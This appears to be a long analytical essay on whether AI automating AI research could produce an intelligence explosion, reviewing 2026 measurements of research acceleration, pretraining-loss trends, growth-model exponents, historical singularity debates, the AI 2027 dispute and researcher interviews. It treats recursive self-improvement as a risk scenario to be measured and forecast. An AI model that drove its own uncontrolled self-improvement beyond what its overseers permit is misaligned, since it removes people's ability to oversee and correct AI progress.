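On this measure, the efficiency of the best models has doubled every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The models' final scores show no change of pace. Efficiency is the more useful scale because it shows how many extra experiments the better judgement is worth. But this trend is based on only eight problems.

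The test also gives AI systems the problems to solve, and they seem worse at deciding which problems to study. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose between two proposals for AI safety research in each of 92 pairs. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six models write more than 90,000 proposals from the literature available in 2025, then compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models predicted the broad directions but were much worse at predicting specific approaches. In "shadow evaluations" from August 2026, researchers rejected AI attempts at their own unpublished research questions.

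These tests count people's choices as correct, so a model with better judgement than people could also score badly. Models are at least improving at smaller decisions. At difficult points in real research sessions, Claude matched researchers' judgement about the next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web.

### Whether the models improve faster

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were near 1.3 or 3.

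Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models reduces the figure to 1.4. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause it. If the 1.9 and 80% figures are right, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

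METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. It saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Outsiders can't properly check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's public report in August had put the speed-up at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one indicator in the private version.

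The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests a different cause, the large-scale use of reinforcement learning to teach models to reason. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, around the time it introduced such models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Epoch AI also links the industry's acceleration in 2024 to reasoning models. Coding agents were too weak then to have caused that acceleration.

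This explanation fits the public scores about as well as METR's does. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data on reinforcement learning, so its judgement deserves some weight. But both companies' scores rose in a roughly straight line before and after the change. In an intelligence explosion, the pace would keep rising as the models improved, and a single doubling doesn't show that.

### Pretraining loss

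In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that doesn't depend on test questions. He published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's code, which it had kept out of their training data. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the two rise and fall together.

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the figures use natural logarithms, that model gave each piece of the actual text a probability about 16% higher on average than GPT-4 did.

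For METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speedup of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

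The earlier line averages over very uneven progress. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that loss then changed little until GPT-5.2 almost three years later, apart from a temporary improvement with the larger GPT-4.5. The recent fall looks so fast partly because OpenAI's pretraining had stalled.

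The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the stall explains the jump. In gw's view, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research and unused computing capacity at once. If gw is right, the fall in loss should slow when the backlog runs out, whereas a growing contribution from AI should keep it going. Anthropic's record gives this explanation some support, because its loss had continued to fall before 2026 and its acceleration since then is less clear than OpenAI's.

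More computation could account for the size of the fall but not its timing. Under the 2020 rule that loss is proportional to C^(−0.050), reducing the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 37 times as much computation. That is a plausible increase since GPT-4, but steady growth in computation would have spread the improvement over the whole period. The rule comes from different data and methods, so this estimate is rough.

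New methods include better training data as well as better model designs. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with different combinations of the public methods and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data reduced the computation needed for a given result 12-fold, and better models reduced it 3.7-fold. Ho and Whitfill said this kind of evidence could make a software explosion seem less likely. But the runs used less than a millionth of the computation that outsiders estimate for GPT-4, and the proportions may differ at full scale.

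The measurement may also have distorted the curve. OpenAI changed how it divides text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer pieces are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some progress if the measurement didn't correct for it. Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

### What loss leaves out

Of these measures, loss comes closest to measuring stored knowledge. A model can predict text better because it knows more facts or because it is better at inferring what comes next, and loss doesn't separate the two. Because OpenAI's sample consists of code, knowledge of medicine or history hardly affects the result. Loss also doesn't measure what a model can work out by reasoning at length before it answers.

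Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 research on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for the limits on AI development that Pachocki proposed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) objects that loss ignores reinforcement learning and so misses much of what makes models capable. He adds that companies could game the measure, and that a limit on loss would encourage them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

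OpenAI's models support the first objection. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The reverse also seems to happen, since OpenAI's loss fell suddenly in 2026 but neither Epoch's index nor a similar one from METR shows a matching acceleration. METR researchers suggest in a December note, described by Techkoll, that models differ in how well they use longer answers, which can raise test scores while loss barely changes.

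### Smaller gains on an old test

Contrary to the companies' recent data, a paper from December 2025 infers diminishing returns from the shrinking gains of successive models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. But no model can score more than 100%, so gains must shrink as scores approach that limit. For example, starting from 70%, models that halved their errors each time would score 85%, 92.5% and 96.25%, and each gain would be half the one before. Errors in the questions lower the highest meaningful score further.

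Epoch's index, which includes harder tests, rose almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the two years before. The paper's conclusion is partly true of OpenAI's pretraining, which had nearly stalled. However, test scores can't show diminishing returns to research without a measure of the research effort behind them.

### Matching the findings to the models

| Finding | Quantity in the models |
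|---|---|
| Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's research | Share of research tasks that AI can do |
| Code volume, agent-workdays and developer trials | Research labour, L |
| Opus 5.5 is 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts | Research taste, T |
| Anthropic's scores rise 1.9 times as fast | Growth of software efficiency, A, mixed with growth in computation |
| OpenAI's loss falls about seven times as fast | A and training computation together, for pretraining only |
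| Data brought more gains than model design | Composition of A |

Together, some of these findings give a rough estimate of λ, the exponent on research effort. If AI doubled the supply of research labour and made progress 1.7 times as fast, λ would be about 0.8. If it quadrupled the supply, λ would be about 0.4. The estimate assumes that Anthropic's index measures software efficiency, which it does only in part. A shortage of computation for experiments would also lower the result.

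gw estimates that five to six months separated GPT-6.2 from the model code-named Spud, which dates from about March 2026, and that the largest training runs usually take three to four months. Training would then take up at least half of the time between generations.

The data provide almost no information about β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Estimating it would require several years of records of research effort and efficiency, but AI has contributed substantially to the research for less than a year. The returns ratio r depends on β as well as λ, so these measurements can't yet show whether r is above 1.

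## Whether such growth can be modelled at all

More data would narrow the range for r, but some critics doubt that equations fitted to research by people can describe research by minds that are better at it. Others accept that such growth might follow an equation but doubt that anyone could identify the right one in time to use it.

### Behaviour and speed

Vinge went furthest, comparing people trying to understand greater-than-human minds to goldfish trying to understand people, and writing of "an opaque wall across the future". But predicting what such minds would do is a different task from predicting how fast they would improve. A weak chess player can predict that a strong program will win without being able to predict its next move. Vinge himself expected the change to come faster than any earlier technical revolution.

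In a 1998 online discussion of Vinge's idea, organised by Hanson, Bostrom pointed out that the idea combined three claims, namely very rapid progress, superintelligence and unpredictability, and that the first two could be true without the third. He considered unpredictability a very strong claim. If nobody could know anything about the world after the singularity, nobody would have a reason to try to make it turn out well. He expected a superintelligence to keep the goals its creators gave it unless they made a serious mistake, so people could use those goals to make some predictions. Finney gave the example of butterflies, which know nothing of human thought but avoid people as they avoid other large animals, and often need to know no more than that.

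Vinge replied with a much weaker claim than that of an opaque wall. He wrote that superhuman intelligence was a plausible eventuality and would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable" than that of the past. He ranked a very fast takeoff first among the possible outcomes, followed by one in which people never learn to manage complex software and so no singularity occurs. Hanson gave up trying to debate Vinge's views on timing, since Vinge didn't treat them as part of the concept.

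The speed of growth still depends partly on how much of their effort machines put into improving machines, which a growth model has to assume. The philosopher Max More noted in the same discussion that very fast minds might find other pursuits just as interesting. Li and colleagues calculate that, with r at 1.39, growth is merely exponential if the share of AI labour that works on AI falls to 53% by the time capability has risen tenfold, and to 15% by the time it has risen a thousandfold. The choices of the machines or their owners could therefore determine whether there is a blow-up.

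### Objections to the speed

Hanson also disputed the speed of such growth. He thought many people imagined an engineer who keeps making itself 1% smarter and finds each step equally hard. If the first step takes a month and each later one goes 1% faster, infinitely many steps take only 101 months. But if each step is also 1% harder than the last, every step takes a month and growth is only exponential. Hanson believed the steps do get harder. Computers had made chip engineers more productive for decades, yet Moore's law had not sped up.

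He added that faster thinking reduces the cost of some kinds of production once, so output jumps once but its growth rate does not rise permanently. That is true of a single improvement, but in a feedback loop each improvement helps to produce the next, so the result depends on whether the gains outpace the rising difficulty of further improvement. Hanson's chip example suggests that the two roughly cancelled out while people did most of the design work.

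Another participant remarked that a simple "resistive term" removes any singularity and that such a term always exists. Whether the term removes the singularity depends on how fast the resistance grows. If dX/dt = 0.1X² and X starts at 1, X reaches infinity in year 10. Subtracting a loss of 0.05X only delays this to year 13.9. To prevent the blow-up, the loss has to grow at least as fast as X².

### Trends or causes

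In the same discussion, the futurist Alexander Chislenko said he and his son had once calculated when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. He argued that extending a trend without studying its causes is a mental exercise rather than a law.

Yudkowsky made this argument at length in 2013. He had once asked Kurzweil why a chart of Moore's law continued at the same pace beyond the point where a $1,000 computer was a billion times as powerful as a brain. Kurzweil answered that superintelligence would provide the means to keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought this reversed cause and effect. Chips improve because engineers work on them, so engineers who work much faster should improve them faster.

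Yudkowsky drew on Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that economists should model the preferences and constraints behind people's choices, because a statistical pattern may not survive a change in policy. For years, higher inflation had gone with lower unemployment. But when the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect it and the relationship shifted. Yudkowsky likewise wanted to model the returns on each kind of "cognitive reinvestment", such as larger, faster or better-designed minds.

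Yudkowsky's example of why such knowledge matters was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reactor's output doubled every two minutes. The rise was this slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had reached the same ratio, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi understood the physics and withdrew the control rod in small steps. Someone who had only a graph of past output would have had no warning that it could grow so much faster. Yudkowsky admitted that nobody understands thinking as well as Fermi understood uranium, so he hoped only for rough answers, such as whether self-improvement can sustain itself.

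Hanson distrusted this approach because new abstractions are easy to invent. He wanted people to test them on familiar cases before applying them to distant ones. He also cited psychologists' findings that people who plan a task in detail tend to underestimate how long it will take, and estimate better when they ask how long similar tasks took. In 2008 he applied this "outside view" to past economic transitions and forecast a new era in which the economy would take between a week and a month to double.

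Yudkowsky agreed that forecasting from similar past cases works for this year's Christmas shopping, which closely resembles last year's. But people who applied the method to AI chose different comparisons. Hanson chose farming and industry, Kurzweil chose Moore's law, and an online commenter chose beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which had come true. This disagreement is a serious objection to Hanson's precise doubling times, but Yudkowsky's alternative led him to predictions too vague to test.

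The software models of 2025 and 2026 partly satisfy both men. They use an equation from standard growth theory that economists have tested on past research, and they treat progress as caused by researchers. But their exponents come from research by people. If AI systems search for ideas differently, Lucas's warning applies to λ and β as it does to Moore's law.

### Ruling it out in advance

In a series of posts for Princeton CITP in January 2018, the computer scientist Ed Felten tried to rule out an intelligence explosion on general grounds. *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* argues that there is no theoretical reason to expect infinite growth and that virtually nothing grows faster than exponentially. The next post treats all faster-than-exponential growth as ruled out, which doesn't follow, because the earlier post notes that such growth need not reach infinity. In the comments,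 the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that world population growth had risen from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, 0.1% and then 1%, and the historical record supports him.

Felten's second argument is better. Chess ratings have risen in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, while hardware and algorithms improved exponentially. Princeton CITP suggests that designing machines may be similar, so that a machine's output as a designer is proportional only to the logarithm of its intelligence, I. Then

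dI/dt = log I

and intelligence grows barely faster than a straight line. This assumes that each unit of design work adds a fixed amount of intelligence. If it adds a fixed percentage instead, the equation becomes

dI/dt = I log I

which is Kurzweil's double exponential. Starting from about 2.7, intelligence reaches about 7 after three units of time under the first equation, and more than 500 million under the second. Chess ratings can't settle which is right, because they show how well machines play, not how much a better designer improves the next machine. Felten did not claim to know the answer. He wanted believers in an explosion to explain why machine design should differ from chess, which was a fair request.

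The economist John Quiggin (John Q, 2005) argued in *The singularity and the knife-edge* that the effect of cheaper computing on economic growth depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price. At an elasticity of 1.2, spending on computing rises by about 15% each time the price halves, and quadruples after ten halvings. At 0.8, it falls to about a quarter over the same ten halvings. In the first case, computing takes a growing share of the economy and growth speeds up. In the second, computing becomes almost free and stops contributing to growth. Growth continues at its recent rate of about 3% only if the elasticity stays very close to 1.

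Economists call a result that requires one exact value a knife-edge. Quiggin found that steady growth was the knife-edge case, though his argument is sometimes presented as an objection to singularity models. He also suggested that the elasticity might be close to 1 because many problems may come to resemble weather forecasting, where steady gains require exponentially more computation. Ord warns against reading too much into knife-edges. In dX/dt = kX^p, exponential growth requires p to be exactly 1, which seems unlikely if p could be any number, but largely because of the choice of formula.

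### The AI 2027 forecast

A dispute over *AI 2027* showed how much a forecast can depend on the choice of formula. *AI 2027* estimated when AI would match the best human programmers, partly by extrapolating METR's time horizon. It gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. In June 2025 the pseudonymous physicist titotal published a long critique, objecting that the forecast assumed this curve and that the data didn't support it.

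Wherever the horizon starts, the curve reaches infinity after ten times the first doubling time, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Suppose that the first doubling takes five months and the target is 2,000 hours, about a working year. AI reaches the target in 34 months from a horizon of one hour and in 45 months from a horizon of one second. If every doubling took five months, the two times would be 55 and 114 months. AI's current ability therefore has little effect on when the accelerating curve reaches the target.

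The forecasters replied that growth in the horizon has to accelerate eventually, because an AI system as good as people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. This is a reason to expect acceleration if such systems are possible, but it doesn't show when acceleration starts or why each doubling should take 10% less time. Horizons have grown faster since 2024, but a single switch to a faster exponential would have produced much the same data so far.

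The forecasters acknowledged some mistakes and revised the model. In December 2025 they replaced it with the AI Futures Model, which put the full automation of coding about three years later than the earlier model had. They moved the date mainly because they now expected AI to speed up research less before then.

Thorstad similarly complains that the growth assumptions in the wider literature lack support. Sandberg argues that a model can be useful even when its dates are wrong, because writing it down forces its author to state the assumptions. The dispute supports this, since titotal could find the flaws only because the forecasters had published their equations and code. But titotal objected to presenting a rough model as rigorous research, not to rough models as such, and Sandberg's argument doesn't address that objection.

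### What a limited record can show

Better data would not have fully settled the argument about the curve, because whether growth reaches infinity depends on the returns at every higher level of capability, and researchers can measure returns only at levels AI has already reached. Ord concludes that such measurements can neither confirm nor rule out a blow-up unless researchers assume a formula.

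Two artificial examples show why. Suppose that X starts at 1 and grows at a rate of 0.1X a year until it reaches 1,000, then at 0.0001X² a year. An observer would see 69 years of perfect exponential growth, and ten years later X would be infinite. Now suppose that X again starts at 1 but grows at 0.1X² a year up to 1,000 and 100X a year above it. X follows a hyperbola until less than four days before it would have become infinite, then grows exponentially and always remains finite.

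Ord still counts high returns over a limited range as some evidence for an explosion, and low returns as some evidence against one. He also suggests tracking how the returns change as capability rises and how far generation times could fall. Near the boundary between two kinds of growth, tiny differences determine the outcome, but measurements of intelligence are rough.

For many decisions, it doesn't matter whether growth would reach infinity. In the second example, X ends up doubling every two and a half days, which would itself be alarming. A government that wants to know whether AI could become a hundred times as capable within two years needs to know the returns only over that hundredfold range. Estimating them still requires extrapolation, but much less than predicting whether growth would reach infinity.

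### A date that depends on luck

If discoveries arrive partly by chance, even someone who knew the right equation could not predict the exact date of a blow-up. In the model by Li and colleagues, each improvement multiplies capability by the same factor, and the random wait for the next one gets shorter on average as capability rises. Chance doesn't affect whether a blow-up happens, which still requires r above 1, but it means the model can predict only a range of dates.

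The table uses their illustrative values, with p = 1.39 and progress initially equivalent to a doubling every 4.5 months. The last three columns are for an observer who wants to distinguish accelerating progress from a constant rate of discovery, with at most a 5% risk of mistaking either for the other.

| Each improvement | Blow-up date (5% to 95% range) | Improvements needed | Average time to see them | Average time left |
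|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.5–17.9 months | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 13.4–21.0 months | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 9.7–31.9 months | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 6.9–57.0 months | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

Good and bad luck average out when progress comes in many small steps, but if it comes in a few large ones, its timing is very uncertain and warning comes late.

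With improvements that double capability, the standard deviation of the time left before the blow-up is always 37% of the expected time left. It is about seven months when 19 months are expected to remain, and about seven days when 19 days are. Li and colleagues therefore suggest tying plans to the current doubling time instead of the calendar. To have a 95% chance of completing a twelve-month response before the blow-up, a government would have to begin while the expected doubling time was at least 5.6 months. In their example it is 4.5 months at the outset, so the chance is already below 95%.

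Uncertainty about r matters even more. Li and colleagues used a range of values for r, with a 74% chance that it is above 1. If it is, the blow-up is certain and the median wait for it is about 17 months, but there is a 15% chance that the wait exceeds five years and a 7% chance that it exceeds ten. Even then, an average date for the blow-up is meaningless, because values of r barely above 1 give such long waits that the average is infinite.

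The number of improvements an observer needs, n, follows approximately from a formula:

n = (12z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3)

ℓ = (p − 1) × log(1 + h)

Here h is the size of each improvement, and ℓ is how much each one raises the logarithm of the rate of discovery. For a 5% risk of error, z is 1.645. With 10% improvements and p = 1.39, ℓ is 0.39 × log(1.1), or 0.0372. The first factor is 3.19 and the second is 8.98, so n is about 29. The exact answer is 30. n is fairly small because the two hypotheses diverge further with every improvement. After k improvements, the logarithms of their rates differ by kℓ. The evidence is roughly proportional to the sum of the squares of these differences, so it grows with n³.

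Real observers would need more improvements, partly because they wouldn't know the initial rate of discovery. Li and colleagues expect that this alone would require about 1.6 times as many, though they haven't proved it. If ℓ could be arbitrarily small, no fixed number would be enough.

Observers also have to decide what to count. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, which it grouped into 372 families of related results, and withdrew three a day later because of a sign error. The number of discoveries could reasonably be put at 722, 719 or 372, and none of these measures how many will help to build better AI.

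### What researchers expect

People who work on AI disagree about the outcome too. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could recursively improve themselves. Twenty considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and 16 raised technical doubts about explosive growth, so at least 11 did both.

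Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvements, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Eleven interviewees mentioned computing power as a possible constraint, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI.

The interviewees offered several explanations for the split. A company researcher said that people at the companies had watched earlier objections to AI progress turn out to be wrong. An academic said that colleagues might dismiss anyone who talked about an intelligence explosion as a crackpot. Sceptics added that companies have to impress investors, and some company researchers said that strong believers tend to leave universities for the companies. These explanations could all be true, so neither group's confidence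 is good evidence by itself.

The numbers don't show what the whole field thinks. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, found some of the 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations, and used an AI system to classify some of the answers. The interviews also took place before most of the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic.

METR's time-horizon estimates are already unreliable above 16 hours, but one company researcher looked ahead to AI systems that could complete 40-hour tasks and said that if METR's trend held, "you can put it on a calendar". Half of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer expected companies to use models that can do AI research internally rather than release them. Outsiders may soon be unable to see many of the improvements they would need to count.
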